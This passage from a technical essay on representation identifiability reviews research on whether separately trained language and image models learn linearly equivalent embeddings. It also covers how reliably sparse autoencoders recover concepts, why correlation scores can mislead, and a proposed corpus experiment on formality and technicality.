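Ambiguous contexts can rule out some arrangements of tokens. Suppose the four-token corpus also contains contexts where a and b are equally likely and the others are rare. The first model can place the embeddings of these contexts in the northeast, between a and b. The second model cannot make both tokens likely, because its a and b point in opposite directions and raising the score of one lowers the score of the other. By this reasoning, text constrains the arrangement of tokens that compete with one another, such as "said" and "replied", much more than the arrangement of tokens that never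 compete.

A related rearrangement occurs in trained image classifiers. The researchers trained networks with two-dimensional representations on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small photographs. In one run, the cluster of trucks lay between automobiles and ships, and in another it lay between automobiles and horses. The test losses were almost the same, at 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between the representations was only 0.55. The KL divergence between the two runs was about 1.1, so the networks made different predictions despite their similar losses. Ten classes are also crowded in two dimensions, and their arrangement might vary less between runs in a wider representation.

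### Distances that do limit the difference

The same paper defines a stricter distance between two models' predictions. For each token, it scales the log-probabilities by how much the token's log odds vary across contexts, subtracts one model's values from the other's, and takes the standard deviation of the difference. It then does the same with the roles of tokens and contexts reversed. Apart from two terms with negligible weight, the distance is the largest of these standard deviations. In the simulation above, the distance stayed at about 1.32 while the KL divergence fell nearly to zero.

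If this distance is at most ε, a measure of dissimilarity between the representations is at most 2dε, where d is the number of dimensions. The measure is zero for linearly equivalent models, and a bound of 1 or more gives no useful guarantee. With 768 dimensions, ε must therefore be below about 0.00065 for the bound to be useful. Even for the two-dimensional CIFAR-10 models, where the limit is 0.25, the distance was 1.55.

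The bound may be too pessimistic in practice. In simulated classification tasks with 20 networks trained at each of several widths, wider networks made predictions that were closer by this distance and had more similar representations.

*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* gives a simpler guarantee. Let D² be the average squared difference between the two models' scores, summed over the vocabulary after centering the scores in each context. The mean canonical correlation between the embeddings is then at least

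1 − D²/(dμ)

where μ is the dth largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of one model's scores. When some directions hardly affect the scores, μ is tiny and the guarantee is weak. This is the same difficulty with weak directions that arises for the diversity condition.

A small KL divergence can limit D², but only if no token's probability falls below some floor τ. D² is then at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the divergence. With a floor of one in ten billion, a divergence of 0.001 and GPT-2's vocabulary, this bound allows a typical score to differ between the models by about 650. The bound adds nothing here, because the floor alone keeps any two scores in a context within about 23 of each other.

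When a small model learns to imitate a larger one, the choice of distance affects how well it preserves the larger model's concepts. In experiments with images, students trained to match the teacher's scores preserved its linearly readable concepts much better than students trained to minimize the KL divergence.

### Earlier layers and preferred axes

Nelson and colleagues' result for earlier layers relies on the later layers roughly preserving distances. If the later layers preserved distances exactly and two runs had identical outputs, any two inputs would be the same distance apart in both runs' earlier layers, because both distances would equal the distance between the outputs. Representations with the same distances differ only by a rotation, reflection or shift.

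If the upper layers instead stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of up to 1 + L, the theorem allows an error proportional to

√(2L + L²)

Distortion of 1 percent gives 0.14 and distortion by a factor of two gives 1.73, so the guarantee weakens quickly. Nelson and colleagues tested this on pairs of small networks that compress each image of a handwritten digit into two numbers and then reconstruct the image. Runs agreed more closely when the reconstructing half distorted less, as the theorem predicts. Distortion is much harder to control in a language model's upper layers.

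Nelson and colleagues then asked how much of the remaining ambiguity linear ICA can remove. The first step, whitening, rescales a representation so that its coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1, which leaves only a rotation undetermined. ICA then chooses the rotation that makes the coordinates as non-Gaussian as possible. If two runs produce the same cloud of points up to a rotation, and the cloud has distinctive axes, ICA finds the same axes in both, apart from their order and signs. To conclude that these axes correspond to concepts, the researchers need further assumptions, including that the latent variables are independent and non-Gaussian.

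The table shows their results for the last layer of two Pythia models with 160 million parameters and different seeds. The errors are fractions of the largest distance between any two representations in the sample.

| How the researchers matched the two models | Average error |
|---|---|
| Reordering coordinates and changing signs | 0.219 |
| ICA in each model, then reordering and changing signs | 0.202 |
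| Best rotation, with one overall scale | 0.150 |
| Best linear map | 0.131 |

Without using paired examples, ICA achieved about 25 percent of the best rotation's improvement. The evidence for linear alignment between such models is weaker than Nelson and colleagues suggest when they call the alignment excellent. They measured the errors on the same data they used to fit the maps, and a linear map between 768-dimensional spaces has about 590,000 coefficients. A single outlying representation could also make every error look small by enlarging the largest distance. Two pairs of image models reached 0.036 and 0.048 by the same measure.

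Some agreement goes beyond what the theorem predicts. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) matched each coordinate of one model with the most correlated coordinate of another. Two Pythia-160M models with different seeds scored 0.30, the highest of any pair. Random rotations lowered the score slightly for every pair. Since predictions alone cannot favor particular axes, the preference must come from the architecture or the training method.

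### Across sizes and model families

Many comparisons involve models of different sizes or from different developers. In *Ventriloquist LLMs*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) tested whether one language model's output layer can use another's embeddings. They fitted a linear map with a shift between the final layers of independently trained models, then passed the mapped embeddings to the second model's unchanged output layer. The combination sometimes generated text. Mapping from a stronger model to a weaker one worked much better than the reverse, probably because the stronger model's embeddings contain distinctions that the weaker one's lack. An invertible map would work in both directions, so these pairs are not linearly equivalent.

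In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated between the spaces of text-embedding models, which turn a whole passage into one vector. They used separate collections of vectors from each model, with no paired examples, and the translated vectors pointed in nearly the same direction as the correct ones. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) uses linear transformations for the same purpose. Translation without pairs would be impossible if the vectors formed a round Gaussian cloud, because every rotation would fit equally well, so the clouds must have distinctive shapes that the models share. But these models produce vectors for comparing passages, so the result does not directly test the theorem about next-token predictors.

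The broadest claim is the platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. Under this hypothesis, networks' representations converge on a shared model of reality as the networks become more capable, even across text and images. Gröger and colleagues repeated the analysis on 204 pairs of language and vision models, using 1,024 captioned images. One measure, linear centered kernel alignment, compares the similarities among all inputs at once. Its correlation with the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after they corrected for chance. The correlation stayed near 0.85 for another measure, the share of nearest neighbors that two models have in common. The researchers conclude that models converge on which inputs are close to one another, but not on the overall geometry.

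*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) disputes the emphasis on neighbors. For each model, it finds the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the inputs, then counts how many links two models share. This overlap also grows with capability, but the trend weakens as the lengths of the links are required to match more closely. The paper argues that the important distinction is between relationships and distances, not between local and global structure. However, its evidence for global agreement is less independent of agreement on neighbors than it seems, because the connecting set always includes each input's link to its nearest neighbor.

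Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared 16 language models on web text. The correlation between two models' distances between passages was about 0.53 over all pairs, but about 0.10 when they compared each passage only with the closest half a percent of the sample. Part of this drop may be statistical, since a narrow range of distances lowers a correlation even if the models' disagreements are no larger. The correlation was 0.33 among sentences that shared a grammatical form but differed in meaning, compared with 0.48 across varied sentences. Linear maps also matched the models worst on the sentences that shared a grammatical form.

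These results matter for research on concepts because they show that models can broadly agree about topics yet disagree about finer distinctions. They do not refute linear identifiability, because most of the measures depend on distances, which a linear map can change. Suppose one model gives three texts the embeddings (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), so that the second text is nearest to the first. If another model's embeddings are the same except that the first coordinate is tripled, the third text is nearest instead, although the two models are linearly equivalent.

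### Explaining a match or a mismatch

The theorem is a mathematical result about models with equal predictions, so a poor linear fit between two runs shows that some premise failed, not that the theorem is false. Further measurements can suggest which premise. If the fit improves at later checkpoints as the two models' scores converge, optimization is a likely cause. If the models disagree only in weak directions, the training text may have done little to constrain those directions. If the fit improves with more contexts, the linear map was probably poorly estimated.

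Existing theory gives little guidance on which of these to expect. In their 2025 position paper, Reizinger and colleagues note that identifiability results nearly always assume unlimited data and a fully trained model, although models with almost optimal losses can still differ in important ways. They call for an extended theory that covers finite samples, data diversity, training dynamics, and the effects of architecture and initialization. They also ask why networks sometimes learn latent variables when no current theorem implies that they should. Their paper concerns self-supervised learning in general, and the same gap applies to language models.

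A good fit can also have other explanations, because two runs on the same corpus share its omissions and correlations, and usually a tokenizer and architecture. Roeder and colleagues warned that identifiability could entrench a biased representation, since every run would learn it. van der Wal and colleagues saw something similar in their Pythia models, which shifted suddenly toward words for men early in training, around when they learned grammatical gender. The bias scores varied considerably between seeds, which the researchers attribute to unreliable benchmarks.

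Separately trained models can also agree because they share an error, such as representing a common misconception as true. Comparing models trained on different corpora helps only if the corpora differ in the relevant respect. If formal texts are usually technical in both corpora, for example, both models may still blend formality with technicality.

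## Testing whether a named concept has been recovered

Researchers can compare two training runs without labeling any concepts, but to test whether a model has recovered a specific one, such as tense or formality, they need texts in which that concept changes and, ideally, nothing else does.

### Counterfactual pairs

Liu and colleagues tested another consequence of their theorem using counterfactual pairs for 27 concepts. The two texts in a counterfactual pair, such as "accept" and "accepted", differ in only one concept. For each concept, they computed the difference between the embeddings of the two sides as the concept's direction, and took the weight vector of the linear classifier that tells the sides apart. They then scaled every vector to length one and took the dot product of each direction with each weight vector. If every classifier responds only to its own concept, the 27 × 27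 table of dot products is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The tables for Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek-R1 models were close to the identity matrix.

The match is weaker evidence than it looks. Each classifier learned from the same pairs that define its concept direction, so the diagonal entries should be large whether or not the concept was recovered. Small off-diagonal entries are also expected, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016. Swapping the two sides of randomly chosen pairs and repeating the calculation would show how much of the pattern appears anyway.

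The pairs also offer a way to evaluate sparse autoencoders, which look for concepts without labels. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each internal vector h of a model as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b

Each d is a fixed direction, and only a few of the activations z are nonzero for any one h. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to one concept. Liu and colleagues trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder on Pythia embeddings and searched each dictionary for the feature that best matched each classifier's probabilities. The average correlation was below 0.8 for all four, including one they designed. The classifiers only estimate the concepts, so their errors could partly explain a low correlation.

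In *Concept Component Analysis*, Liu, Gao and colleagues tested their unmixing method on the same 27 concepts. Its best version had correlations of about 0.70 to 0.80, against 0.60 to 0.70 for sparse autoencoders. They chose that version partly for its score on these concepts, but most of the alternatives scored almost as well.

They also trained classifiers on the extracted features for 113 labeled datasets, with 4 to 128 examples each. Their method often did better than sparse autoencoders, but the differences were not statistically significant. It also did better on nearly all of another eight datasets, whose test texts differed systematically from the training texts, for example through randomly inserted letters. These results show that the features are useful, but not that each feature matches one concept, because a classifier can combine several blended features.

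Most of the 27 contrasts are between single words, so these tests, like the entropy measurements, can show that a model tracks tense but cannot show that it tracks irony or a writer's attitude. Pairs for such concepts are hard to write. Making a paragraph about enzymes informal without making it less technical would mean replacing words that make it both formal and technical. Even "accept" and "accepted" differ in length and frequency as well as tense. A feature that blends formality with technicality could respond correctly to every formality pair, so detecting the blend requires pairs that change only technicality.

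### Retraining with a new seed

If a sparse autoencoder finds the concepts a model uses, retraining it from different random weights should find them again. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training several autoencoders on the same data in the same order. They matched the features of two runs one to one and counted a feature as shared if its cosine similarity with its counterpart was at least 0.7. The runs shared 42 percent of about 33,000 features for Pythia-160M and 30 percent of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B. Some unshared features had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so a researcher with a single run would miss concepts that another run found.

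Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) reply in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* that better training avoids much of this instability. They chose the settings that made runs most consistent and reached an average similarity of 0.80 between matched features on Pythia-160M, with about 83 percent of matched pairs above 0.58. The average is not directly comparable with the 42 percent, which is a share above a threshold. Their dictionary was also half as large and covered a different part of the network.

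Consistency depended strongly on how often a feature was active.

| Activations per million tokens | Features | Average similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

The theoretical case for consistency also has a diversity condition. If at most k features are active at once and no two combinations of them produce the same vector, the dictionary is unique up to order and scale when the data contain enough combinations. For d features, the theorem that Song, Muhamed and colleagues adapt uses k × C(d, k)² examples, where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from d. That is about 940,000 examples for 16 features with three active, and a number with 363 digits for 16,384 features with 64 active. No corpus can meet the theorem's count for a dictionary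 of realistic size. Far fewer examples can be enough in practice, since 50,000 gave nearly perfect recovery in their simulation with 16 features.

Training runs that disagree with each other can still recover the true features. In another simulation, dictionaries with 160 features for 80 true ones had an average similarity of 0.95 with the true features but only 0.77 with each other. The spare capacity had let runs converge on different near-copies of the same feature.

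In a larger experiment, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*) trained 96 sparse autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, but a smaller group reappeared in almost none. These unstable features were active less often and mostly tracked surface details such as word fragments, and removing them had little effect on predictions. Together, however, they spanned similar subspaces in every run. This resembles the rotated Gaussians, where the data determine a space but not its axes.

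### How sparse autoencoders merge concepts

A sparse autoencoder can blend concepts that the language model keeps apart, because its training favors descriptions with few active features. Suppose that out of 1,000 texts, 490 are both formal and technical, 490 are neither, 10 are only formal and 10 are only technical. A dictionary with one feature for each concept needs 1,000 activations to describe them all. Adding a third feature for "formal and technical" reduces this to 510, but the formality feature is then inactive in 490 of the 500 formal texts. Training favors this merging more strongly when the concepts are correlated. If they were independent, with 250 texts in each group, the third feature would reduce the total only to 750.

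Feature absorption is a related failure, in which a specific feature takes over cases from a general one. A dictionary might contain a feature for words that start with L and another for "lion". If the lion feature includes the direction for the initial letter, the general feature can stay inactive on "lion", and anyone using it to find words that start with L will miss "lion". Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main reason why runs with different seeds learn different features, because longer training increases absorption but made their runs more alike.

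In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of correlation directly. They generated about 382,000 sentences labeled for voice, tense, sentiment and domain, then made pairs of values, such as positive sentiment and science, occur together more often. They used these sentences to train probes and sparse autoencoders on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, without changing the language models. The probes' scores held steady up to a correlation of 0.5 and then declined. So a probe can get worse at separating two concepts even when the model's representation of them has not changed.

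Most sparse autoencoder features responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over several features. It generally took about ten features to predict a concept fully. When the researchers steered the model with the best feature for one concept, other concepts often changed too. Good separation scores did not predict whether steering would change only the intended concept.

### Learning from sparse shifts

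*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) trains an autoencoder on the differences between the embeddings of two texts. Concepts that are the same in both texts cancel out. Suppose some pairs differ only in formality, F, and others only in technicality, T. An autoencoder with one feature for F and another for T can describe each difference with one nonzero value, but it would need two if its features were the blends F + T and F − T. Preferring fewer nonzero values therefore rules out the blends. The paper proves that this method identifies a steering direction for each concept that varies within pairs, up to order and scale.

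Their proof assumes that the model represents concepts linearly and that the number of varying concepts does not exceed the embedding's dimension. It also requires diverse pairs, much as mechanism sparsity requires diverse actions. For any two varying concepts, each must change in some pairs where the other stays fixed. If every pair changed both formality and technicality, separate features for the two concepts would also need two values, so sparsity would no longer favor separate features.

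The table shows the MCC between concepts and their best-matching features in Gemma-2-2B.

| Dataset | Sparse shift autoencoder | Best ordinary sparse autoencoder | Labeled probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two concepts that may change together | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The largest advantage was on the correlated concepts, but there each pair changed only one of the two concepts, which supplied the variation that the correlated texts lacked. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues suggest that researchers could also pair texts at random, but pairs that differ in only one concept would then be harder to find. Two random web pages differ in most concepts, and they almost never have exactly the same value for a concept that varies by degree, such as formality.

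Mueller and colleagues found that this method's score stayed steady even when two concept values were completely correlated in its training data. They acknowledge that separating completely correlated concepts requires further assumptions, so the correlated sentences alone cannot explain the steady score.

Variation is still needed when a method models the relationships between concepts. *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (Song, Sun and colleagues, 2025) extends sparse autoencoders to features that influence one another within and across tokens. For n features, its guarantee requires at least 4n linearly independent changes. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, also lists data coverage among the factors that affect whether features are recoverable.

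### When high scores mislead

Even a high MCC is not proof of recovery. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, prove that the score approaches 1 for blended representations as the correlation between the true variables approaches 1. Suppose formality and technicality have equal variance and a correlation of ρ, and a feature equals their sum. Its correlation with each of them is

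√((1 + ρ)/2)

The blend's correlation with each concept is 0.71 when the correlation between the concepts, ρ, is 0, 0.95 when ρ is 0.8, and 0.99 when ρ is 0.96. In the version of MCC that Mueller and colleagues describe, both concepts could match the blended feature, which would score 0.99 for each when ρ is 0.96. Testing on balanced texts, where the concepts are uncorrelated, would lower the score to 0.71.

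Random features can also score well when labeled texts are scarce. In one simulation with half as many features as samples, pure noise had an MCC of 0.83. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues estimate that, in n samples, the best of m random features will correlate with a concept at roughly √(2 log m / n). For 16,384 features, this is about 0.62 with 50 labeled texts and 0.14 with 1,000. They therefore recommend reporting a random baseline alongside every score.

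Some versions of MCC average only over matched pairs, so missing concepts don't lower the score. A representation that keeps one of ten concepts perfectly and loses the other nine then scores 1. The score can also be too low. In simulations that spread each variable over more and more features, MCC fell from about 0.85 to 0.65, although the features together still determined every variable. This could lower the scores of sparse autoencoders, which often spread concepts this way.

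Correlation and noise do not inflate R², but it can be high for blended variables, as in the tests on physical scenes. A convincing test therefore needs balanced texts, a random baseline and an intervention, as well as a score.

### A proposed experiment on the training corpus

Mueller and colleagues varied the correlation in the data for their probes and autoencoders. Researchers would have to vary the language model's own training text to find out whether a pretraining corpus varies enough. The design below is a proposal, and its numbers are illustrative.

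The researchers would choose an open model whose training text they can search, such as OLMo or Pythia, and two concepts that are correlated in that text, such as formality and technicality. They would then use two classifiers, independent of the model, to find documents that show one concept but not the other, such as formal text that isn't technical.

Suppose 10,000 documents in a sample of one million truly disagree. If each classifier is wrong 2 percent of the time, about 48,000 documents will appear to disagree, and four fifths of those will be errors. People would therefore have to check a sample by hand to estimate the true count.

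Next, the researchers would train models with about 160 million parameters on versions of the corpus that differ in how many documents disagree. Each version would contain 10 million documents, half of them formal and half technical.

| Disagreeing documents | Correlation between the concepts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.9998 |
| 100,000 | 0.98 |
| 5 million | 0 |

A fifth version would repeat 1,000 disagreeing documents 100 times each, to separate the effect of the number of disagreeing documents from the effect of their variety. With five seeds per version, the experiment would need 25 models.

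The versions should match in topic, length and source. Otherwise, a model might learn the style of one website instead of the difference between the concepts. The version with no disagreements would be the hardest to build, because even a formal, technical article may quote a casual remark. Artificial sentences would solve that problem but make the test less realistic.

The test set would contain 4,000 texts, with 1,000 for each combination of the two concepts, and edited pairs that change one concept at a time. The main measure would be how accurately the feature identifies formality on the 2,000 texts that are either formal but not technical or technical but not formal. A feature that tracks formality alone would score near 100 percent, one that tracks both equally near 50, and one that tracks technicality alone near 0.

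A probe trained on labeled texts might succeed just by learning which words are formal, even in an untrained network. The training and test texts should therefore share as little vocabulary as possible, and the probe's accuracy on an untrained network should be the baseline.

The researchers would also steer each model toward formality and ask people to rate how formal and how technical its output is. If formality rose by 1 standard deviation and technicality by 0.1, the intervention would be selective. Rises of 0.6 and 0.5 would suggest that it changes a blend of the two.

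If a model trained on few disagreements blends the concepts, either separating them would barely lower its loss or training missed a better solution. To find out which, the researchers could take a model trained on the balanced corpus, continue training it on the corpus with 1,000 disagreements, and check that it still separates the concepts. They would then compare its loss with that of a model trained only on the second corpus.

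This comparison should use held-out disagreeing documents, because they are too rare to affect the average loss much. The researchers should also subtract any advantage that the model trained on the balanced corpus has on other documents, since that corpus may have taught it other useful things.

The next table gives example results for three possible causes of failure. Percentages are accuracy on the disagreeing test texts.

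| Measurement | Data at fault | Optimizer at fault | Probe at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled probe, 1,000 disagreements | 55% | 55% | 95% |
| Labeled probe, 100,000 disagreements | 93% | 60% | 96% |
| Best sparse autoencoder feature, 100,000 disagreements | 90% | 58% | 60% |
| Loss advantage of the model that separates the concepts | about 0 | 0.15 nats | about 0 |

The data would be the likely cause of a failure to separate the concepts if separation improved with more disagreements between them and blending them barely raised the loss when disagreements were few. The optimizer would be the likely cause if ordinary training blended the concepts even though this clearly raised the loss, especially if longer training or some seeds avoided the blending. The probe would be the cause if the sparse autoencoder failed where a labeled probe succeeded and interventions were selective.

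If a labeled probe separated the concepts but steering changed both, the result would be ambiguous, because the model might contain the distinction without using the direction that the probe found. If models trained with no disagreements blended the concepts differently across seeds at the same loss, that would be direct evidence that the corpus leaves the concepts underdetermined. If every seed separated them anyway, the separation would have to come from something else, such as the architecture or disagreements that the filter missed.

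The experiment would also estimate how many disagreeing documents a model needs, and researchers could compare that number with the count in the original corpus. In this example, the original corpus has 100,000 disagreeing documents per 10 million, enough for 93 percent accuracy if the data are the limiting factor. Larger models trained on more text might need fewer, so researchers would have to repeat the experiment at several sizes before applying the estimate to larger models.
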